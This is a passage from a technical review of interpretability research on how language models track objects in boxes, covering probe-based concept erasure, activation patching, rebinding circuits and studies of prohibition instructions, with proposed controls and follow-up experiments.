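Suppose each vector has two numbers and the probe has one row of weights, W = (3, 4). A positive score means "removed" and a negative score means "exists". The pseudoinverse of W is a column with entries 3/25 = 0.12 and 4/25 = 0.16.

| | After a removal | After a placement |
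|---|---|---|
| Vector h | (2, 1) | (0.2, −1.4) |
| Probe score Wh | 10 | −5 |
| Readable part W⁺Wh | (1.2, 1.6) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Projected vector h′ | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| New probe score Wh′ | 0 | 0 |

The two vectors differed only along the direction that the probe reads, so the projection makes them identical, and later layers receive the same vector at this token for the removal as for the placement. The projection doesn't change the rest of either vector, so both still score 5 along the perpendicular direction (4, −3).

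In a real model, a property rarely lies along one direction, and a new probe can often still detect it after the projection. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, training each new probe on the projected vectors. In one test, a linear classifier at first separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Tang and colleagues describe a projection with the weights of their three-way probes and mention no further rounds. If such an erasure has no effect, part of the tag may remain.

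A variant reverses the readable part instead of deleting it. Subtracting W⁺Wh twice changes the first vector in the table to (−0.4, −2.2), which scores −10, so the probe now classifies it clearly as a placement. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) used this method on BERT, a model that fills in missing words, in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. Altering the signal for whether a verb was inside a relative clause raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points. This worked only in the middle layers, although probes could read the signal in every layer.

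*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned erasure into a general test of whether a model uses a property. The test compares the loss of accuracy from deleting the property with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting information about parts of speech lowered BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 90%.

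### Erasing the tag in a removal sentence

Tang and colleagues took 100 items for each operation, each with a single operation and a correct original answer. They projected the vector at one token of the operation, in one layer at a time, and let the model complete the text. Suppose that Box 2 contains the clock and the jar, and the text removes the jar. An answer can then meet two criteria:

| Answer after the erasure | The removed object returns | The other objects stay |
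|---|---|---|
| clock | no | yes |
| clock, jar | yes | yes |
| jar | yes | no |
| book | no | no |

Only "clock, jar" meets both criteria, and it is the answer the model should give if the text contained no removal. The second criterion excludes edits that merely garble the answer.

In CodeLlama-13B, erasing the tag at the object token brought the removed object back when done in early layers, most often at layer 3, but erasing it at the box number did not. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast.

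Tang and colleagues also erased the tag at CodeLlama-13B's box number over many layers, because later layers could rebuild a tag erased in only one layer from the other words in the sentence. They erased it either from the first layer up to a chosen one or from a chosen layer to the last. In separate tests, they reversed the remove tag and strengthened the exist tag, the corresponding signal that an object is in a box. None of these edits at the box number restored the removed object.

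The probes were more accurate at the box number, which would have suggested the opposite result. Their accuracy also peaked in later layers than the erasure's effect did. A layer can read only what a vector contains at that point. If the information is erased at the object too late, other tokens have probably already collected it. Tang and colleagues have not traced where the information goes next.

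They repeated the erasure at layer 3 in texts with up to twelve operations, only one of which affected the queried box. Erasing at the object token worked about equally well wherever the removal was in the text, which matches the probes' steady accuracy at that token. Erasing at the box number failed throughout.

### Adding and moving objects

For PUT, an erasure succeeds if the added object disappears from the answer and the original objects stay. Here the box number does matter, since erasing the exist tag there met both criteria in a few early layers of CodeLlama-13B.

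Erasing the exist tag at the object token worked less well, because the model often stopped naming the original object too. In about 80% of these errors it named an object one position away from the right one, and in about 10% it listed objects from the start of the text. It usually still named as many objects as before, so Tang and colleagues suggest that the model tracks the number of objects separately.

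The PUT result shows that a projection at a box number can change the model's answer, so neither the method nor the choice of token can fully explain why the removed object did not return after the REMOVE erasures.

The results for MOVE combined the two patterns. Erasing the remove tag at the object token brought the object back into the box it had left, while erasing the tag at the box number did not. The results for the box the object entered resembled those for PUT. Tang and colleagues conclude that a MOVE puts a remove tag on the object and an exist tag on its new box.

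If removal is global, the exist tag must be able to outweigh the remove tag. Otherwise, moving the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 would suppress it in Box 1 too, and the model could not have answered these items correctly. One way to check is to erase the remove tag in a MOVE sentence and measure the apple's score in Box 1, which should rise if removal is global.

### From one effective tag to global removal

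The argument for global removal has four steps:

1. Erasing the tag at the object restores the removed object, so the suppression depends on the vector there.
2. Erasing the tag at the box number does not restore it, so the suppression does not depend on the tag there.
3. The vector at the object cannot depend on which box the sentence names, because the box number comes later.
4. The suppression is therefore the same whichever box the sentence names.

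Step 3 follows from the way a transformer works. Step 2 is the weakest, for three reasons.

First, both success criteria depend only on the answer, which can hide a small effect. Suppose the jar drops out of the answer once its logit falls by more than 1. The tag at the object lowers the logit by 2, and a record at the box number lowers it by another 0.5. Erasing the record at the box number leaves a drop of 2, so the jar stays out. Erasing the tag at the object leaves a drop of 0.5, so the jar returns. The record at the box number would seem to have no effect, although it contributed a fifth of the total drop. Measuring the jar's logit after each erasure would avoid this problem.

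Second, erasing the tag at the box number does not necessarily erase the number itself. The vector at "2" may still encode that the sentence is about Box 2, and the model could combine this with the tag at the object when it answers. To test this directly, the experimenter can use items with two pills, swap the vectors at the box number between "Remove the pill from Box 0" and "Remove the pill from Box 3", and then ask about Box 3. If the answer does not change, the model is probably not using the number.

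Third, the model may build the tag at the box number from the one at the object. Erasing the object's tag early would then delete both tags, while erasing the box number's tag would leave the object's in place. If either tag is enough to suppress the jar, the experiment would give the observed results even though the model uses both. To test this, the experimenter can erase the tag at the object but keep the box number's vectors from the unedited run.

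The graded suppression in the last-token scores suggests that step 4 is too strong, because some signal seems to distinguish between boxes. The erasures are compatible with this if that signal is weak, as in the example with 2 and 0.5. They support the weaker claim that most of the suppression, though not necessarily all, comes from a tag without a box.

#### The search for a positional signal

One candidate for the weaker signal is a record of each pill's position in the description, which could distinguish two pills that have the same name but are in different boxes. Tang and colleagues looked for such a record by copying vectors from one removal sentence into another.

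In the example, the original text removes the apple, and the orange comes before the apple in the description. The copied vectors come from a text that removes the first object. If the record contains a position, the model should now treat the orange as removed and name the apple. If the record refers to the object by name, the copied vectors should not have this effect.

Tang and colleagues tried this on 200 items with CodeLlama-13B, copying the vectors at the object, the box number, the full stop or the whole removal sentence. Copying the whole sentence worked best, but the model still gave the predicted answer in only about 15% of items. When they copied vectors in a single layer, the effect peaked around layer 13, near the layers where positional information mattered for PUT and the opening description. They conclude that some positional information is present but is not the main signal.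 A minor positional signal would fit the weak suppression specific to the named box, but the experiment does not show that the two are the same.

### Repairing the behavioural failures

If the remove tag causes the model to leave out objects that should still be in the queried box, erasing the tag should bring them back. Tang and colleagues tested this on the failed items from the three behavioural scenarios, again at the object token and in one layer at a time. The last column is the degeneration rate multiplied by the share of failures that the erasure repaired.

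| Scenario | Model | Degeneration rate | Failures repaired, best layer | Repaired items as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | CodeLlama-13B | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Wrong box | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Same name | CodeLlama-13B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Same name | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Put back | CodeLlama-13B | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Put back | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

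There is no baseline without a removal, but the same-name results partly make up for this. If the erasure only deleted the tag, the tag was responsible for the missing pill in about 41% of all items for CodeLlama-13B and 20% for Llama-3.1-70B. These shares may be too high, because a random change to the vector could also change the model's answer when the decision is close.

Reporting only the best layer also inflates the reported repair rate. Suppose the true repair rate is 0.60 in each of ten layers, and the experimenter tests each one on the same 81 failures, about as many as Llama-3.1-70B had in the same-name scenario. If the ten estimates were independent, the highest would average about 0.68. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because the estimates for different layers come from the same failures. Choosing the layer on half of the failures and scoring it on the other half would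 remove the bias.

The value of 0.50 for Llama-3.1-70B in the put-back scenario is almost uninformative because it is based on so few failures. A failure rate of 0.01 on 300 items could be two to four failures, given rounding, so the erasure repaired either one of two or two of four.

CodeLlama-13B's low repair rate in the put-back scenario is more informative. It fits the model's trouble combining objects from the description with objects from a PUT better than it fits the need to put the operations in order, because order no longer matters once the removal has no effect. In the text, the peach goes into Box 0 and never comes out, so the model should name both the apple and the peach.

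Even a successful repair works by disabling the removal. In the same-name example, a model that now correctly names the pill in Box 3 would probably also name it in Box 0, even though it was removed from there in the text. The erasure can help diagnose a failure, but a working fix would have to keep the removal and limit it to one box.

### Why a successful edit does not prove the location

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe a case where edits gave convincing evidence for a wrong conclusion. They started from an earlier method for making a model's answers more truthful, which uses probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and adds a "truthful" direction to their outputs. The method worked much better on these heads than on random ones, which seemed to show that the selected ones encode truthfulness.

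The researchers then trained the edits to be as effective as possible instead of calculating them from average outputs. With these edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both were nearly as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. When they edited only one head at a time, five of 24 chosen at random worked as well as full fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. There was no special location for truthfulness, even though the first comparison had seemed to find one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a 2023 study of stored facts, similarly notes that a successful edit does not show whether the edited component is necessary or the best one to change.

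The example applies only partly to removal, because a projection is less likely than a trained edit to succeed by accident. A projection can only delete what is already in the vector, while a trained edit can add a new behaviour. The example also raises doubts about what failed edits show. The random heads seemed unimportant until Wang and Veitch found a better edit for them, and the box number could likewise seem unimportant because the probe's directions are the wrong ones to change.

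#### Deleting the tag or deleting the word

The success at the object token has another possible explanation. The probe for the jar in Box 2 must output "does not exist" at the tokens of other objects and "exists" or "removed" at "jar", so some of its weights must distinguish "jar" from other words. A projection that uses the weights for all three labels also deletes that information, which may leave the model with an instruction to remove something unspecified. The model would then name both the clock and the jar, and so meet both criteria. This would happen wherever the model normally stores the removal, because even a purely local mechanism needs the object's name.

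A narrower edit would delete only the direction that separates the two relevant labels, by replacing W with the single row

w_removed − w_exists

Another option is to reverse the tag along this direction. Tang and colleagues report reversing the remove tag only at the box number, where it had no effect. If the same edit at the object brought the jar back while a probe could still identify the word as "jar", the tag would be a much more likely cause than the loss of the word.

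#### Controls that the study has and lacks

A random-direction control has to delete as many directions as the real erasure. One three-way probe has at most three directions, but all 700 probes together could have up to 2,100. Tang and colleagues refer readers to their code for the details of the projection.

The number of projections can decide the outcome. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests on BERT. In two of them, random deletions did more damage than targeted ones. Both tests involved more than 760 projections, and BERT's vectors have 768 numbers. Two methods that are more precise needed at most 45 projections, and with them targeted deletions always did more damage than random ones.

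| Control | What it would test | In the study of removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the other objects stay in the answer | Whether the edit causes general damage | yes |
| Erase the tag at the box number | Whether any edit to the removal sentence restores the object | yes |
| Erase the exist tag at the box number of a PUT | Whether an edit at that kind of token can work at all | yes |
| Delete random directions at the object | Whether any deletion of that size disables the removal | not reported |
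| Delete only the difference between "removed" and "exists" | Whether the tag matters apart from the word | not reported |
| Erase the tag at "Remove", "from" and the full stop | Whether other tokens also hold a usable record | not reported |
| Train the best possible edit at the box number | Whether the failure there comes from a poor edit | not reported |

The last control would be informative mainly if the trained edit failed to restore the jar. An edit that restored it could have added a new signal instead of removing an existing one, as the random heads show. If even the best edit at the box number failed, it would be much harder to argue that the model relies on a record there.

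## Whether the result extends to other instructions and models

Every removal instruction that Tang and colleagues tested names an object and then a box. Other instructions change the described world without naming an object, and some forbid a word instead of removing an object. Studies of these instructions help show which parts of the result are specific to removal.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

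Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. These are followed by the instruction "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" and a question about what Box R contains. The right answer is the sock, although no sentence places the sock in Box R.

A model could work out the new contents of every box as soon as it has processed the swap (full re-encoding). It could also leave the original links alone and apply the swap only when it answers (rebinding at retrieval). If each box shares an index k with its object, as in Feng and Steinhardt's account, swapping boxes i and j only changes which index the model looks up:

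ρ(k) = j if k = i, i if k = j, and k otherwise

Box R has index 0 and Box S has index 1, so a question about Box R leads to ρ(0) = 1, and the object with index 1 is the sock.

Oh and Demberg tested four models trained to follow instructions, with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They applied activation patching, one token and layer at a time, to 300 pairs of texts that differed only in the words for one box or object. Information about the sock went straight from its mention in the description to the answer. Under full re-encoding, it would have passed through an updated vector for the sock's new box. Information about the boxes took effect mainly at tokens after the swap.

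They also compared copying the vector at the full stop after the swap with copying it at the final colon, where the model answers. Copying at the full stop mainly affected the answer about Box R, while copying at the colon had a stronger effect for all three boxes. The strong effect at the colon is weak evidence for either account, because the last token determines the answer under both. The limited effect at the full stop is more informative, although a model could still spread the new contents over several tokens.

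Next they looked for the attention heads responsible. They kept a small set of heads and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. They counted an answer as correct if the right object had the highest logit among the candidate objects, so guessing among three objects would give an accuracy of 0.33.

| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Heads kept | Accuracy with these heads | Accuracy with random heads |
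|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 38 of 672 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 83 of 768 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 40 of 1,024 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

In Gemma-2-9B, one group of these heads determines which position the model attends to. Oh and Demberg copied only these heads' attention pattern from a second text to the original. When the answer to the second text was in the first position instead of the second, the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, rose by 6.79. When the second text had the same layout but different objects, the logit of its own answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26.

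The details vary between model families. Shifting the index in the query vectors of these heads moved Gemma-2-9B's scores towards the wrong object by 4.25, compared with 0.48 for a random direction. In the two Llama models, the same edit had no more effect than a random one, and the index seemed to be mainly in the key vectors.

These results count against the explanation that models remove objects globally because they cannot use box names when they apply an update. A swap instruction gives only box names, and three of the four models still answered almost perfectly. Updating at retrieval is also compatible with local removal, since a model could check at the query whether the removal sentence names the queried box. But a removal sentence also names the object, so a model could follow the simpler rule of removing that object from every box.

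Oh and Demberg list PUT and REMOVE among the changes still to be tested. A proposed test connecting the two studies is to tell a model that Box 0 contains a pill and a clock and Box 3 contains a pill and a jar, and then give it the instruction "Remove the contents of Box 0". This sentence has no object word that could carry a tag. If the model keeps the pill in Box 3 after this instruction but drops it after "Remove the pill from Box 0", naming the object probably extends the removal to the other box.

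### Several bindings on one token

A record of a local removal has to tie an object to a box and mark the pair as removed. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) study how much of this kind of information fits on one token. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, lists of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits. Their probe had several sets of weights, which they call slots, and learned which set to use for each character.

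At the tokens that describe a character, the probe predicted that character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. The directions for the two traits were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11 between their probe weights. Across all characters and positions, accuracy was 29.7% with one set of weights, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four.

This casts some doubt on Tang and colleagues' finding that remove tags do not accumulate from sentence to sentence. Each of their probes used a single set of weights to detect a removal both in its own sentence and from later ones. If the model stores earlier removals along a different direction, as Qwen3-32B does with earlier characters, such a probe could miss them. A probe with several slots would be a fairer test.

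Even if that probe succeeded, the model might not use the information the probe found. When Bogdan and Lindsey edited the information about the previous character, the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?" changed. The same kind of edit had almost no effect when the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, or what the tall character was called. For those questions, the model relied on the tall character's own tokens. Asking what is in a box is more like asking for the tall character's name, which suggests that a record of the removal in the sentence that describes it matters more than a copy later in the text.

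A further test used sentences that require the model to attach two links to one word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model had to say who prepares or consumes what, with a 50% chance of guessing right. A model that stored one link per object and guessed the other would score 75%. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B, often failed. Most models were nearly perfect when each link had its own sentence.

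Tang and colleagues' same-name items avoid this difficulty because each pill has its own token in the description. If the description instead read "Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill", a model would have to link the single word "pill" to both boxes. It might then fail to report the pill in Box 3 because it never linked the two properly, and the error would look like global removal.

### Models trained to track permutations

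Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that transformers can learn to track a complete state. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, which are fairly small, to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements.

The models learned the task without simulating it step by step. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements into one, then combined the results, using the fact that

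a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

Each layer doubles the stretch of text covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements (2⁷ = 128). Other models first worked out whether the number of two-object swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then found the correct order among the rest by a similar pairwise procedure. These models tended to do worse on longer sequences.

The method a model learned depended on its architecture and starting weights, and sometimes only on the order of the training examples. Models first trained on the odd-or-even question were more likely to learn the method that uses its answer. A shortcut that works on the training data can therefore shape the final mechanism, so data with unique objects could plausibly favour removing an object everywhere, though no experiment has tested this.

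So the absence of a readable whole-world state in CodeLlama-13B does not reflect a general limit of transformers. The permutation models had to output the full arrangement after every step, which ordinary text rarely requires. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference also arises because their own texts name each object in the operations, so a model can collect the objects at the end without tracking them through the changes.

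Permutations never delete anything, so they involve no choice between local and global removal. Li, Guo and Andreas also leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

Local removal requires less computation than permutations do. If every sentence names both the object and the box, whether object o is in box x depends only on the last sentence that places o in x or removes it from x. The model only has to find that sentence. Swaps that don't name the objects require it to combine a chain of updates, because each swap acts on whatever the earlier ones left in the boxes. Global removal applied in order works like local removal, except that a removal of o from any box counts. Neither removal rule needs more layers than the other, so a lack of depth is unlikely to explain why a model removes globally.

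### Instructions not to mention a concept

An instruction such as "Do not mention knives" also suppresses a word. Ramnauth and Scassellati, whose control for unrelated prohibitions served earlier as a model for removal experiments, tested 17 concepts with 136 descriptive prompts, each in five versions. The table uses their example "Describe an arctic environment". Similarity measures how close the output's meaning is to the concept.

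| Condition | Added instruction | Outputs that name the concept | Mean similarity | Outputs analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | none | 10.0% | 0.275 | 408 |
| Direct mention | include a white bear | 48.3% | 0.395 | 408 |
| Direct prohibition | do not mention a white bear | 0% | 0.284 | 375 |
| Indirect prohibition | do not allude to a large white arctic mammal | 0% | 0.282 | 380 |
| Unrelated prohibition | do not mention flowers | 12.3% | 0.299 | 408 |

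The drop from 48.3% to zero may overstate the prohibition's effect. The 48.3% rate comes from prompts that ask for the concept, and without such a request the rate is 10.0%. The zero may also be partly due to the analysis, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that named a prohibited concept. The two prohibition conditions have 33 and 28 fewer outputs than the others. If all the missing outputs had named the concept, the true rates would be 8.1% and 6.9%, only slightly below the 10.0% rate with no instruction.

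The probes on Llama-3.1-8B still detected the concept under a prohibition, and the output's meaning shifted towards the concept. In matched pairs, similarity rose from 0.273 without the concept to 0.285 with the direct prohibition. This increase was small (d = 0.23, about a quarter of a standard deviation) and a tenth of the increase from a direct mention.

Outputs written under an unrelated prohibition, "do not mention flowers", were about 0.012 closer to the white bear than outputs written under the direct prohibition. Any prohibition may therefore bring the output closer to the concept, and naming the concept may reduce that effect. The exclusions could also produce this gap, because outputs that name the concept stayed in the absent and unrelated conditions and raised the similarity there. Keeping those outputs makes the reported shift of 0.012 harder to find. Excluding them from every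 condition would show which explanation is right.

#### The words in the prohibition

"Do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear", so a probe may just detect those words in the prompt. Scores at the concept's own tokens support this. Before the first layer, where the vectors represent only the words themselves, the mean probe score was 0.802 for both the direct prohibition and the direct mention, compared with 0.219 when the concept was absent. By layer 12, the prohibition scored 0.830 and the mention 0.903, so the instruction may slightly weaken a signal that comes mostly from the wording.

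The indirect prohibition describes the animal as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" instead of naming it. Averaged over layers, the probe scored 0.138 with the concept absent, 0.553 with the indirect prohibition and 0.772 with a direct mention, and the order was the same in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Repeating the exact name therefore cannot fully explain the higher scores. But the description shares the word "white" with the name, and an instruction to include such a mammal would probably raise the score too. The study did not test such an instruction, so it cannot separate the effect of forbidding a concept from the effect of describing it.

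The attention figures in the main text contain an error. Mean attention to the concept's words is given as 0.001 under the prohibition and 0.012 under direct mention. The reported difference is −0.002, but subtracting these means gives −0.011. The appendix lists 0.01189 for direct mention and a difference of −0.00194, which implies about 0.010 for the prohibition, so "0.001" is probably a misprint. With the corrected figure, attention falls by about 16%, rather than the more than 90% that 0.001 would imply. The comparison with unrelated prohibitions used only seven pairs and found no clear difference on average.

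#### Why this does not test the scope of suppression

The prohibition in this study covers the whole output, so a model that suppresses "white bear" everywhere follows it perfectly. The results therefore can't show whether a model suppresses more than it was told to. Removing a pill from Box 0 is different because the instruction applies only to that box, and a model could wrongly remove the pill from other boxes too.

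What does carry over is that a probe may still detect the pill after a successful removal.

### A proposed test with a scoped prohibition

A test of scope needs a prohibition that applies to only one part of the output. For example, researchers could ask a model to describe a kitchen and then a workshop, but to mention no knives in the kitchen. A model that respects the scope should mention knives in the workshop as often as it would without the prohibition.

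The experimenter should supply the same knife-free kitchen description in every version and let the model write only the workshop. Otherwise the versions that allow knives would often mention a knife in the kitchen, and that could change what the model writes next. The rates in the table are invented.

| Instruction | Workshop descriptions with a knife |
|---|---|
| You may mention knives in the kitchen description | 0.50 |
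| Do not mention knives in the kitchen description | 0.35 |
| Do not mention knives in either description | 0.05 |

All three instructions contain the word "knives", so the word alone cannot explain their different effects. The kitchen prohibition doesn't cover the workshop, but it lowers the rate there by 0.15, a third of the 0.45 reduction from the full prohibition. Testing an instruction that forbids spoons in the kitchen would show whether any prohibition has this effect.

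A cautious reader might infer from the kitchen prohibition that the user would rather not have knives in the workshop either. That inference would be less natural if the user gave a reason that applies only to the kitchen, such as that it belongs to a nursery school. The experimenter could also start the workshop description with "On the workbench lies a sharp" and measure the logit of "knife" as the next word, to detect suppression too weak to change the text.

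### Newer models and written-out reasoning

The two models in Tang and colleagues' behavioural tests date from 2023 and 2024, and both completed the text without writing out their reasoning. The comparison of scores covered more model families but used unique objects. None of the studies cited so far reports the same-name or wrong-box test on a model from 2025 or 2026, or on any model that wrote out its reasoning, so the degeneration rates should not be read as estimates for current models.

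The closest evidence comes from the sentences about Alice and Bob, which test binding rather than removal. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, mostly answered correctly where large open models failed, and within each family the more capable model did better. These results show that a basic failure in older models can disappear in newer ones.

The results do not show how the newer models succeed. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities. A model might compress each person and verb into one vector, keep the two pairs in separate slots, or store one pair on a neighbouring token. Outside researchers cannot inspect the vectors of these closed models, so they would have to test removal using the models' answers and matched controls.

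Such tests also need to separate an immediate answer from one that follows reasoning. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote the start of the model's reply so that the next word had to be the answer, and they included only models whose providers allowed this. A test of removal could do the same by starting the reply with "Box 3 contains the".

Tang and colleagues propose that written-out reasoning helps with entity tracking because it splits the task into shorter stretches, over which the remove tag at the box number fades less. They did not test this explanation, and their own erasures suggest that the model relies on the tag at the object, which does not fade.

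Reasoning could help in a simpler way, by restating what is in the boxes. If the model writes "Box 3 still contains the pill" after the removal sentence, that statement works much like a later PUT, and Llama-3.1-70B almost always named an object that the text had put back. But writing that statement correctly is the same task as answering the original question. A model that treats the pill as removed from every box may leave it out of its reasoning and then copy the mistake into its answer.

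An experimenter could separate these two steps by comparing three versions of the same-name items. In the first, the model answers directly. In the second, it lists the contents of every box before answering. In the third, the experimenter inserts a correct list after the removal. If only the inserted list restores the pill to the model's answer, the model can use a correct restatement but cannot produce one. If the model's own list also does, written-out reasoning is enough to avoid the error, even if the model still makes it when answering directly.
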